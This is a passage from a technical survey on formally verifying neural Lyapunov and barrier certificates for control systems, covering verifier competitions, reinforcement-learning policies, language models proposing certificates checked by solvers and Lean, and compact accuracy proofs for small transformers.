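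In every successful run, the verifier proved that V decreases on the whole square, apart from a small neighbourhood of the target. The certified areas in the box therefore depend on how well a level set of V fits inside the square, and are a poor measure of the controllers. For the pendulum, the PLNet's level set fills 23% of the square and the quadratic's fills 10%.

A circle would fill 79%, but the level sets cannot be perfect circles because no controller can make the sum of the squared angle and the squared angular velocity fall everywhere. If the pendulum is momentarily at rest, its angle is the same one time step later in this discrete-time model, and its squared velocity can only stay at zero or rise. The ratio ν/μ limits how elongated a PLNet's level sets can be. In single runs on the pendulum, a ratio of 2 gave an area of 262 and a ratio of 32 gave 64. Training could not succeed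 with a ratio of 1, because it would force the level sets to be circles.

The quadratic baseline came second on the pendulum and had by far the largest expanded region for the vehicle, more than twice that of the PLNet. It also took the least total time on both systems. Yang and colleagues also note that quadratic functions are often easier to train, and they chose them for their hardest systems. On these tasks, a quadratic certificate is often good enough if the controller can adapt to it. The pendulum was an easy case, though, because its motor can produce about eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal.

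### Verifiers in competition

Each year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs verifiers on a common set of problems, using hardware of equal cost. The 2026 edition included two benchmarks about certificates for control (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

In LSNC-ReLU, a small ReLU network approximates the dynamics of a planar quadrotor. For each of the 80 problems, a verifier must decide whether the Lyapunov conditions hold between two levels of V, with less than half a minute per problem on average. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither proved any properties.

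The other benchmark, CERSYVE, contains safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables. Six of its 12 properties are true and six are false. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 within the limit of about 90 seconds per problem. Marabou ran out of memory on one. Three verifiers also solved all 186 problems about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

However, the competition's results are not equivalent to Marabou's, because the competition does not require a proof that a separate program can check. The organisers name requiring such proofs as a long-term goal. This would make a difference because NeuralSAT scored perfectly on CERSYVE in the same year that 94 of its answers on other benchmarks were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

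*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven verifiers, compared with 13 in 2026. α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2025 its developers added a method that discards parts of a box as soon as the verifier proves them safe, and reported that this more than halved the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, did not exist a year earlier. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

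The 2026 competition also required a counterexample's input to satisfy the problem's constraints exactly. Earlier competitions allowed violations within a small numerical tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct.

### What joint training selects

Joint training changes the controller to fit the certificate. When Li and colleagues stopped after their first stage, every simulated run of the cartpole and the planar quadrotor converged, but gradient search found violations of the Lyapunov condition in every trial. The second stage removed these violations by adjusting both networks, so the cartpole controller they eventually certified differed from the one that had first worked in simulation.

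Yang and colleagues also penalise large weights, which makes the networks smoother and the verifier's bounds tighter. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's quadratic baseline goes furthest in fitting the controller to the certificate, since the certificate is fixed and only the controller can change. These experiments therefore show that gradient descent can find certifiable policies for pendulums, vehicles and small drones, but they don't show how many good policies are certifiable.

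Even for these controllers, the certified region can be much smaller than the region where they work. The PLNet's certified area on the pendulum grew sixfold when the verifier also checked states outside the training box, with no change to the controller. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, a pendulum with a stronger motor, whose controller measured only the angle, converged from many starting states outside the certified region. The lidar quadrotor reached its target height from most of the states in its box. Yang and colleagues plot these regions but do not estimate what share of the working region the certificate covers.

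The lidar quadrotor is the largest of these systems with a proof of convergence, and four of its eight variables are estimation errors. Li and colleagues also simulated more than a million runs of the twelve-variable quadrotor, and every run converged. But longer gradient searches often still found states where V increases, even after much additional training, so V is not a certificate. The policy may have a different certificate, or it may fail from a starting state that the simulations missed.

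## Reinforcement-learning policies certified after training

Joint training adapts the policy to the certificate, but engineers often start with a trained policy that already works. Such policies commonly come from reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error to lower its total cost. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms also train a second network to estimate that cost, and this network is a natural candidate for a certificate.

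### The policy's own value function

The value function of a policy is the total cost of its run from a given start:

J(x₀) = ℓ(x₀) + γℓ(x₁) + γ²ℓ(x₂) + …

Here ℓ is the cost of one step, including the cost of the action, and the discount factor γ makes later costs count for less. With γ = 1 and ℓ(x) = |x|², J is the infinite sum that certifies every exponentially stable loop. Reinforcement learning normally uses a γ below 1. Since J(x) = ℓ(x) + γJ(F(x)), the value then changes in one step by

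J(F(x)) − J(x) = ((1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ(x))/γ

J therefore falls only where the immediate cost exceeds (1 − γ)J(x). It rises where the immediate cost is low and most of the cost comes later.

This happens in a plant with two state variables, x⁺ = y and y⁺ = u, and cost x² + u². The best policy is u = 0, because every run then reaches the origin within two steps and the control term u² stays at zero. The policy's value function is J = x² + γy². On the run from (0, 1) to (1, 0) to (0, 0), J rises from γ to 1 on the first step. Adding a residual term cy² prevents this rise if c > 1 − γ, because the sum x² + (γ + c)y² becomes y² after one step and so falls by x² + (γ + c − 1)y².

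*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) builds on a theorem by Romain Postoyan and colleagues for linear plants with quadratic costs. In this setting, semidefinite programming finds such a residual if γ is close enough to 1.

Their example is the plant x⁺ = 2x + u, with cost x² + u². With discount factor γ = 1, the best policy is about −1.618x, the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.382x, and the value function J is 4.236x². A smaller γ gives a weaker policy, and the loop is stable only for γ > 1/3. At γ = 0.3 the state grows by 8% at each step, but J is finite because the discount shrinks the costs faster than they grow. A finite value function is therefore not evidence that the state converges.

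Postoyan's theorem certifies this loop only for γ > 0.809. The gap between 1/3 and 0.809 comes from the test, since J is a multiple of x² and falls at every step whenever the loop is stable. The test doesn't use the policy itself. It uses only the facts that the cost is at least x² and that J is at most 4.236x², which together bound the change in J by

(4.236(1 − γ)/γ − 1)x²

This is negative exactly when γ > 0.809. A residual term does not improve the bound here.

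### Letting the value rise for a few steps

Long and colleagues also relax the condition on V, using a definition by Annika Fürnsinn, Christian Ebenbauer and Bahman Gharesifard. For some fixed number of steps M, every start x₀ other than the target must satisfy

(σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂) + … + σ_M V(x_M))/M < V(x₀)

The weights σ may depend on x₀. They must not be negative, and their average must be at least 1.

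This still proves convergence. If V were at least V(x₀) at all of the next M states, the left side would be at least V(x₀), which the condition rules out, so at least one of those states has a lower value. Moving to the state with the lowest value and repeating the argument gives a sequence of states along which V decreases. If V and F are continuous and the condition holds throughout a closed and bounded level set of V, then V tends to 0 along this sequence, for the same reason as with an ordinary Lyapunov function. Consecutive states in the sequence are at most M steps apart, and a run that is close enough to the target stays close to it for M steps, so the whole run converges.

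The loop that multiplies positive states by −2 and negative states by −0.25 has no polynomial Lyapunov function in x. But x² meets the relaxed condition with M = 2, σ₁ = 0 and σ₂ = 2, because two steps always halve x.

For constant weights, there is an easy way back to an ordinary Lyapunov function. With M = 2 and σ₁ + σ₂ = 2, take

W(x) = V(x) + (σ₂/2)V(F(x))

In one step W changes by exactly (σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂))/2 − V(x₀), which is negative. Long and colleagues give a different formula, but their proof drops a positive term, and their W can rise. The relaxed condition thus certifies no additional systems. It allows a simpler V, but the verifier has to analyse several copies of the closed loop.

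The relaxation also means that a level set of V is no longer an inductive invariant, because a run may leave it for up to M − 1 steps before returning. As with k-step barrier functions, proving safety then requires a separate check that these excursions avoid the unsafe states.

For the plant x⁺ = 2x + u, Long and colleagues report that using two steps lowers the bound on γ from 0.809 to 0.623, and that longer horizons bring it close to 1/3. These figures are doubtful because the theorem behind them has a sign error as printed. One of its matrix conditions holds whenever an auxiliary matrix is large enough, so the theorem would certify every discount factor, including 0.3, for which the state grows. The convergence argument above doesn't depend on that theorem.

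### Pendulum and cartpole policies

For nonlinear plants, Long and colleagues replaced the quadratic residual with a neural network φ:

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01|x|²

They trained φ together with a second network that outputs the weights σ, and left the policy unchanged. The tasks came from Gymnasium and the DeepMind Control Suite, two standard collections of control problems. In the first task, a motor must swing a pendulum upright with a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The pendulum has to swing back and forth to gain speed, so a useful V must allow it to move away from upright at times. In the second task, a cart swings up a pole and balances it.

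| Task | State variables | Algorithms that trained the policies | M | States sampled | Radius left out around the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 2 | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 15 | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 4 | SAC, TD-MPC | 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

The condition held at every sampled state. This is statistical evidence, though Long and colleagues call it certification. If 10,000 random states contain no violation, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.03% of all states violate the condition. For a million states the figure is 0.0003%. A violation in an even smaller set would still break the proof, and a run could get stuck there. The sampling also does not cover the excluded ball, which these policies may circle without settling.

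The formal proofs in the same paper are for other controllers, which Long and colleagues trained together with V. They fixed the weights in advance and used at most three steps. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved the condition for a pendulum with a strong motor, a path-following vehicle and a planar quadrotor with six state variables. Going from one step to three raised the certified area from 42.9 to 89.6 for the pendulum, but only from 21.8 to 23.9 for the vehicle. The quadrotor's certified volume rose from 103 to 114. Verification took longer with more steps. Verifying the reinforcement-learning policies would require analysing 15 or 20 copies of the policy and plant, plus the networks for V and the weights, which Long and colleagues describe as still computationally challenging.

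### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, obtained full proofs for a harder task, in which a 12-kilogram spacecraft must dock with another while moving in a plane. Its state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity, and its thrusters deliver up to 1 newton along each axis. Its speed in metres per second must never exceed 0.2 plus about 0.002 times its distance from the other craft in metres, so at 10 metres the limit is 0.22 metres per second. Docking means coming within half a metre of the other craft, and the proofs use a slightly smaller square as the goal.

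Mandal and colleagues simulated each policy from 4,000 random starts after reinforcement learning and found that the policies learned to dock more easily than they learned to stay safe. A policy with two hidden layers of 32 units docked every time but broke the speed limit in 95% of runs. One with 64 units per layer docked every time and never broke the limit, while one with 200 units per layer broke it in 8% of runs. To keep verification tractable, they chose two hidden layers of 20 units for the policy and two of 30 for the certificate.

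Their certificate V has to satisfy three conditions, for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state;
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state;
- if V(x) ≤ β and x is not in the goal, then V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) − ε.

V keeps runs away from unsafe states, as a barrier function does. It also has a lower bound, so it cannot keep falling by ε forever, and every run must reach the goal. Mandal and colleagues used β = 1, α = 1.00001 and ε = 10⁻⁷. With this ε, the proof allows up to ten million steps for each unit by which V can fall. In simulation, the policies with at least 16 units per layer needed 50 to 60 steps on average.

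With five trials per task and a limit of 12 hours for each, training a network to satisfy all three conditions succeeded only once, for starting positions within 1 metre of the target along each axis. Mandal and colleagues therefore fixed V by hand at −10 in the goal and at 1.2 in the unsafe states. The second condition then holds automatically, and the verifier only has to check that no step from the region V ≤ β enters an unsafe state. With this change, all five trials succeeded for starts within 2 metres, and two of five succeeded for starts within 3 metres. None succeeded for 4 or 5 metres.

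### Certificates in sequence

To cover a larger area, Mandal and colleagues split the journey into stages. The first controller and certificate, π₀ and V₀, cover a small square around the target. The second pair covers a larger square but only has to reach a state that V₀ certifies. A third pair can lead to the region that V₁ certifies, and so on. A simple rule picks the controller for the current stage and switches when the spacecraft reaches the next region. Each stage ends after finitely many steps and avoids the unsafe states, so the whole journey does too.

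| Starting positions (metres along each axis) | Stages | Fastest total time | Successful trials, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 1 | 1.2 h | 5 of 5 |
| up to 3 | 1 | 1.0 h | 2 of 5 |
| up to 4 | 1 | none within 12 h | 0 of 5 |
| up to 5 | 2 | 1.8 h | 5 of 5 |
| up to 7 | 3 | 2.5 h | 5 of 5 |
| up to 9 | 4 | 3.6 h | 5 of 5 |
| up to 11 | 5 | 5.7 h | 5 of 5 |

The times cover training and verification but count only the fastest of the five trials at each stage. Three of the five trials failed on the 3-metre square, the first stage in the sequence that ends at 11 metres. Running the trials one after another would take far longer than 5.7 hours.

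Composition also keeps each proof small. The verifier handles one controller and one certificate at a time, using the previous certificate to describe the goal, so the total size grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages. No general method exists for choosing the stages. Mandal and colleagues picked the squares by hand and left finding good rules for this to future work.

In this study, reinforcement learning produced an initial controller, and counterexample-guided training then adjusted it together with the certificate. Each stage has its own controller, so the certified policy switches among up to five networks. The proofs don't apply to the policy that reinforcement learning originally produced.

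### An attempt on the original docking policy

In a companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) did test an existing policy for this task, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They tried to prove that within k steps either the distance to the target or the speed falls by some minimum amount. They measured both as the sum of absolute values along the two axes, which suits a verifier for ReLU networks. In many regions, the verifier found counterexamples for every k they tried. One run started almost at rest less than a metre from the target, moved steadily away, and turned back only after many steps.

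This run rules out one simple measure of progress, but it doesn't show that the policy is bad, because a different function might decrease along the same detour. The researchers changed the policy instead of looking for such a function. They rewarded direct approaches, cut the layers to 20 units and started training runs within 5 metres of the target rather than within 150. They had divided the state space into 71 regions, and the new policy passed in all of them. The largest k was 12, and the slowest region took 72 minutes.

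Even this proof does not show that the spacecraft docks. If distance and speed alternated between (2, 1) and (1, 2), one of them would fall at every step, but the spacecraft would never arrive. Long and colleagues' condition excludes such cycles because it uses a single function. Mandal, Newell and colleagues recognised this gap and left the missing property to future work.

### Policies under random disturbances

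*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but adds random noise to the plant. Its certificate proves that, with probability at least p, the system reaches a target without becoming unsafe. As in Xue's conditions for noisy systems, V is never negative and must not rise on average. Here V must also fall on average until the run reaches the target. It is at most 1 on the initial states and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe ones. Because V is never negative and falls on average, it climbs from 1 to 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p, which bounds the chance of reaching an unsafe state before the target.

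For p = 99.9999%, V has to reach a million on the unsafe states. A function that steep needs a very fine grid, because the verifier checks one point in each cell and uses a bound on the slope to cover the rest of the cell. Badings and colleagues train the logarithm of V instead, which only has to reach 13.8. In one of their worked examples, this allows cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension. They verified specifications with probabilities as high as 99.9999%. But their training loop also updates the policy, so these results don't answer the question for a fixed policy either.

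### Exact answers about a candidate

A verifier's failure to prove a candidate often doesn't show whether the candidate is wrong. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for barrier functions in continuous time. A barrier function B represented by a ReLU network is linear on each of many polyhedra, so the boundary B = 0 consists of flat pieces. Under mild assumptions, every run that starts in the region B ≤ 0 stays there if and only if the motion never points outwards through any of these pieces.

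The corners where pieces meet do not need a separate test. Because the dynamics are continuous, if the motion at a corner points outwards through one of the pieces, it also points outwards at nearby points inside that piece. An earlier exact method examined every combination of polyhedra that meet at the boundary, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

The program finds one flat piece of the boundary by bisecting the line between an initial and an unsafe state. It then moves from each piece to its neighbours until it has listed the whole boundary, which works only if the boundary is connected. On each piece, it looks for a state where the motion points out of the region. If it finds one, the candidate is wrong. If a solver proves that no piece contains such a state, the region is invariant. Similar checks cover the initial and unsafe states.

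Ren and colleagues tested 24 candidates on four systems with two to six state variables. They proved 17 correct and refuted seven. The time required rises steeply with the number of state variables. A network with 32 hidden units took 4 seconds on the two-variable system, while one with 20 units took 5.5 hours on the six-variable system.

### Why a search fails

A failed search for a certificate can mean that the policy is unsafe. Simulation is the easiest way to check, since one unsafe run rules out a certificate in any language. It revealed the docking policies that broke the speed limit, and Long and colleagues left out a PPO-trained cartpole policy after simulation showed that it failed from some starting states. Even if every simulated run is safe, the policy may not be, but the other explanations are then worth considering.

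Many failures occur because verification is too loose to prove a valid certificate. The earlier exact method proved only five of Ren and colleagues' 24 candidate certificates. On the other 19, it returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. The new test showed that 12 of those 19 were valid and seven were not.

Badings and colleagues' verifier makes a similar distinction as it runs. If V itself breaks a condition at a grid point, the candidate is wrong and training has to continue. If only the bound for the surrounding cell fails, the verifier splits the cell and tries again. Splitting doesn't always produce an answer. On the docking task, Mandal, Newell and colleagues followed the spacecraft from cell to cell and kept finding cycles, even in finer grids, though a cycle of cells may not correspond to any real run.

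The policy also affects how loose the bounds are. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* compares two policies that control a simple vehicle almost identically. One was trained with a strong penalty on loose bounds and the other with a weak penalty, and the same fast verifier gave much tighter bounds for the first. Two equally safe policies can therefore require very different amounts of computation to prove safe.

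Once a verifier has refuted a candidate, the remaining possible causes are the training and the size of the network. Ren and colleagues' results point to training. Each of their four systems had at least one valid certificate, so none of the seven refutations came from an unsafe system. The refuted networks were also not especially small. On the two-variable system, single-layer networks with 32, 64 and 96 units were valid and one with 128 was not. In the docking study, two of five trials succeeded for the 3-metre square with the same network sizes, although the controller also differed between trials.

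None of these experiments shows that a certificate network was too small. Proving that would require an argument covering all possible weights, like the lower bounds on the degree of polynomial certificates. Weaker evidence would come from freezing one policy, training certificates of several sizes many times each, and testing every candidate exactly. If small networks always failed and larger ones succeeded, size would be the likely cause. Long and colleagues froze their policies but checked certificates only on sampled states, and Ren and colleagues used an exact test on benchmark equations without a trained policy.

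Marzari and colleagues write that methods that learn a certificate "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", since the verifier can run out of time. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes verifying the certificate while the system runs. A monitor predicts the region that the system may enter next and verifies the certificate only there. Each check is smaller, but it may reveal a violation only when the system is already close to it.

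## Language models proposing certificates for 105 dynamical systems

A neural certificate can take almost any shape, but a verifier may have to examine thousands of cases to check it. A one-line formula is much easier to check, but someone has to guess it first. Control engineers have long done this from experience with similar systems, and researchers have recently tried using language models to guess the formulas. Cao and colleagues published a strict test of this idea in October 2026. Their program, LLM2Cert, prompts a language model for a certificate, and also for a policy if the task needs one. It then tries to prove every condition exactly as stated.

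### From proposal to proof

The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, receives the equations, the initial and unsafe states, and any limits on the action. It returns a formula, from which the program derives a list of conditions. The program first tests these on 5,000 sample states and reports any violation back to the model. Passing this test proves nothing. (By contrast, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, compute the training loss over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves the conditions.)

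Most conditions then go to SMT solvers, which have 30 seconds to show that no state violates them. If the solvers fail, the model writes a proof in Lean, with at most six attempts and 15 minutes per condition. The program fixes the statement and takes only the proof from the model, so the model can't weaken the condition. When a candidate fails, the model receives the reason and proposes another, up to five candidates per system within 40 minutes.

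Cao and colleagues follow one system through the whole process:

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₀

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

Both actions must lie between −1 and 1. The initial states form a disc of radius 0.6 around the origin, and the unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², with u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²)

Here B is positive on the safe side. There are four conditions:

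- The actions stay within their limits. They do, because |x|/(1 + x²) is never more than 1/2.
- B is at least 0 on the initial states. Its lowest value there is 0.64.
- B is negative on the unsafe states. The nearest one is 1.83 from the origin, where B is about −2.34.
- B rises wherever B = 0, so no run can cross the unit circle outwards.

The solvers proved the first three. The fourth contains a cosine, which two of the solvers, Z3 and Yices, do not support. dReal supports cosines but needs finite bounds on the variables, and the problem leaves them unbounded. The remaining solver, cvc5, ran out of time.

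The model then found a proof in Lean. On the unit circle, B changes at the rate

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

Since x₁² and x₂² are at most 1, the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. The third is at least −0.7 because x₁x₂ lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The fourth is never negative, so B rises at a rate of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Two earlier attempts had failed because of small mistakes in a lemma's name and in the syntax for applying a lemma.

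The proof uses only one fact about the cosine, that it is never below −1. A person could also have helped dReal by adding the constraint that both variables lie between −1 and 1 on the circle, which the condition already implies. A solver's success can depend on how someone writes the condition.

### A benchmark with fewer easy systems

A year earlier, *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 safety problems, 68 of which also require finding a policy. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 from a single prompt, and 90 when the program also showed it a similar solved problem and returned the errors the solvers found. GPT-4o solved 17 and 46 under the same two conditions.

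Many of these problems are easy. In one that Taheri and colleagues present as a case study, the next state is (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁), so every step shrinks the state a hundredfold. Others provide a separate, unlimited action in every equation, so the policy can cancel the dynamics completely. Cao and colleagues kept only 32 of the 100. They removed 54 because feedback cancels the nonlinear terms or because the extra variables add nothing essential. Those 54 included all nine systems with five or more variables.

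Their own benchmark, DynaCertBench, has 80 systems from the literature, 11 extended versions of known systems and 14 new ones. Only seven of the 80 have five or more variables, but 25 of the full 105 do. The tasks are 54 safety problems, 26 stability problems, 12 region-of-attraction problems and 13 searches for an invariant set.

| Version of LLM2Cert | Literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
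|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| Solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full system | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The first row counts runs of the full system that succeeded without feedback. These runs had both kinds of checking available. A single guess with two ways to check it did better than up to five guesses with only one way to check them, which suggests that proving certificates was a greater obstacle than guessing them.

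Cao and colleagues also tested each kind of checking separately on the 81 final certificates. Solvers proved 59 of them, including all 41 for polynomial systems but only 18 of the other 40. Raising the time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per condition let them prove only one more. Lean proved 64, including 34 of the 40 for non-polynomial systems. In the full system, 52 of the 81 certificates needed no Lean proof of their individual conditions. Those 52 rely on the solvers being free of bugs, whereas a small, separate program checks every Lean proof.

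In *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026), a language model with two billion parameters proposes only the terms of a Lyapunov function, and convex optimisation chooses the coefficients using sample states. Before any special training, the model solved 64 of 600 generated systems when it had to write complete formulas and 126 when it proposed only terms. With training and a local search, the total rose to 326. On 109 systems from the literature, the program found accepted functions for 92, compared with 68 for a sum-of-squares tool. These figures are not comparable with Cao and colleagues' 81, because functions could be accepted on the basis of numerical tests as well as formal proofs.

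Fu and colleagues' program found some certificates that are much shorter than the published ones. For the system dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂, an earlier certificate has eight terms with coefficients such as 0.86584. The program found x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², which works on the same disc.

### Relaxed conditions in published certificates

Cao and colleagues compared LLM2Cert with five earlier tools on the 51 systems that at least one of those tools could handle. The earlier tools certified 19 systems under their own conditions, but only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions. The other eight failed because the tools used relaxed versions of these conditions, which are common in published work. LLM2Cert certified 40 of the 51 systems.

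According to Cao and colleagues, the original versions of 21 of the 29 stability and region-of-attraction tasks from the literature exclude a ball around the target, with radii from 0.01 to 0.4. For one pendulum, a radius of 0.4 excludes every state in which the pendulum is motionless and within 23 degrees of upright.

Excluding a ball around the target can hide a fault. Ruikun Zhou and colleagues left out a ball of radius 0.1 when they studied a path-following controller in 2022. Cao and colleagues found that this controller doesn't hold the system still at the target, the same fault as in Chang and colleagues' code, so they changed the task to finding a new policy.

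Numerical tolerances have a similar effect. dReal can return "δ-sat", which means that a violation exists if the condition is loosened by a small amount δ. This neither confirms nor refutes a certificate, and it is almost unavoidable near a target. For example, under dx/dt = −x, the function x² decreases at rate 2x². At x = 0.002, that rate is below 0.00001, the tolerance of one of the earlier tools.

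Other authors replace functions that a solver can't handle. Taheri and colleagues' program uses Taylor polynomials for sines and cosines where necessary. In the example above, replacing cos x₁ with 1 − x₁²/2 changes the rate on the unit circle by less than 0.02, well within the margin of 0.3. At x₁ = 4, however, the polynomial gives −7. Without a bound on the error, the solver's proof applies only to the approximate system.

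Four of the eight lost results ended in δ-sat. The other four came from SynNLF, a tool that checks sums of squares in floating-point arithmetic, and failed the stricter check. This does not make all eight certificates false. LLM2Cert itself certified 17 of the 19 systems, so at least six of the eight systems with lost results have a certificate that meets the exact conditions. For those systems, the earlier tools reached the right conclusion without a complete proof.

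### The 24 systems without a certificate

LLM2Cert failed on 24 of the 105 systems. The failure rate was highest for invariant sets (6 of 13), followed by regions of attraction (4 of 12), stability (5 of 26) and safety (9 of 54). Cao and colleagues do not report failures by dimension, but LLM2Cert failed on 6 of the 14 new systems, which all have five to ten variables, and on 14 of the 80 systems from the literature, most of which have fewer than five.

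They also recorded the last event in each failed run:

- 13 ran out of time during work on a Lean proof;
- 6 reached the deadline without a usable proposal;
- 3 ended with invalid Lean output;
- 1 hit a limit on calls to the language model;
- 1 ended when the model reported that it could not complete a proof.

Three of these runs also contained a confirmed violation of another condition, so at least some of the candidates were wrong. A different formula could still work for those systems, and most of the other failures on the list involved time limits. Earlier tools had certified two of the 24 systems under their own relaxed conditions. Taheri and colleagues had attributed their ten failures to complicated mixtures of trigonometric and exponential terms, and LLM2Cert has since solved eight of them.

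### When no certificate of the required form exists

For at least two of the 105 systems, a short argument rules out every certificate of the required form. The first is a safety problem:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁

The initial states are those where neither variable is positive, and the unsafe states are those with x₁ > 0. The system is safe because as long as neither variable is positive, neither can rise. The exact conditions require B to be at least 0 on the initial states, negative on the unsafe ones and strictly rising wherever B = 0. The origin is an initial state with unsafe states arbitrarily close to it, so a continuous B must be 0 there. But the origin is also a rest state, so B cannot rise there, and no continuous B meets all three conditions.

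The weaker condition that B never falls along any run doesn't help. Runs on the line x₁ = x₂ > 0 move away from the origin, so B would start near 0 and could not fall, yet every state on that line is unsafe. Andrew Sogokon and colleagues had certified this system in 2018 using several functions together, so the obstacle is requiring a single function.

The second system is an invariant-set problem with a line of rest states that passes through the unsafe region. Every run either leaves the permitted area or converges to a rest state, and the only rest state off the line is unsafe. A closed invariant set that avoids the unsafe region must therefore contain a state on the line. B must be 0 at some point on the line between that state and the unsafe region, and that point is again a rest state. Both systems must therefore be among the 24 failures, and more computing time would not help with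 either. The second system still has suitable invariant sets, such as a single safe rest state.

Whether the strict condition holds also depends on the policy. In one of the safety problems, a robot that can drive and turn must stay inside a box. Standing still is obviously safe, but it makes every state a rest state, so B never rises and the strict condition fails. This policy would immediately satisfy the weaker condition.

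A search can also fail because its certificate language cannot express a valid certificate. Fu and colleagues build their functions from powers, products, exponentials, sines and cosines of the state variables. All such functions have convergent power series, so none of them can certify Liu and Fitzsimmons's cubic system. Cao and colleagues include that system in their benchmark, and their language allows division, which the system's short rational certificate requires.

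### Policies that are short formulas

When a task asks for a policy, LLM2Cert chooses the policy and certificate together. As with joint training, a success therefore provides little evidence about policies that were already trained. LLM2Cert also prompts the model to try constant and linear policies before nonlinear ones.

The benchmark contains almost no trained policies. One of the closest is a pendulum controller with a single artificial neuron:

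u = 20 tanh(−23.29θ − 5.27ω)

Here θ is the angle and ω the angular velocity. The Lean proof in the example worked because the closed loop had a few terms that the model could bound one at a time. If the policy were a ReLU network with even 16 hidden units, the same condition would contain 16 more terms, each with its own kink. Cao and colleagues did not test whether a language model can write such proofs.

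## Small transformers with proofs of their accuracy

A short proof about a network with thousands of weights needs some account of what those weights do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of trained networks, look for such accounts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used one to construct proofs about small transformers. Each transformer takes a few numbers as input and outputs the largest. It doesn't control anything, so there is no plant and no unsafe state. The proofs instead show that its output is correct for at least a certain share of all possible inputs.

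A program takes the weights of any network of this design and computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A general theorem states that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, so the record of running the program on one network proves a bound for that network. Since the theorem is short and the same for every network, the length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the record.

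### How the network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind language models, from different random starting weights. Each input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Training used less than 2.5% of them, and the networks reached an average accuracy of 99.92%.

Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no ReLU units. The head gives each input number x a weight proportional to e^(a(x)), and the four weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1. A possible answer t then gets the score

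w₁V(x₁, t) + w₂V(x₂, t) + w₃V(x₃, t) + w₄V(x₄, t) + D(x₄, t)

and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. The tables a, V and D follow from the trained weights. D is a direct contribution from the last number, which also influences a. The order of the numbers has a small effect too.

The tables show how the network works. When x increases by 1, a(x) rises by about 1.24, almost regardless of the last number, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. For the input 50, 49, 20, 7, the head gives 77% of the weight to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49. For x of about 7 or more, V(x, t) is largest at t = x, so the head copies the number it attends to. D and the order of the numbers have little effect.

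### From 16 million inputs to 64³ cases

The brute-force proof consists of running the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. For inputs of k numbers with v possible values each, and internal vectors of length d (here 32), the number of operations grows as v^(k+1)kd, which is exponential in k, so the proof isn't compact.

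A much shorter proof uses the way the head combines its inputs. Let m be the largest number in the input and t a wrong answer. The network prefers m to t if the score of t minus the score of m is negative. Write δ(x) for V(x, t) − V(x, m), and D′ for the same difference in D. Multiplying by the sum of the e^(a(x)), which is positive, turns the condition into

G(x₁) + G(x₂) + G(x₃) + G(x₄) < 0, where G(x) = e^(a(x))(δ(x) + D′)

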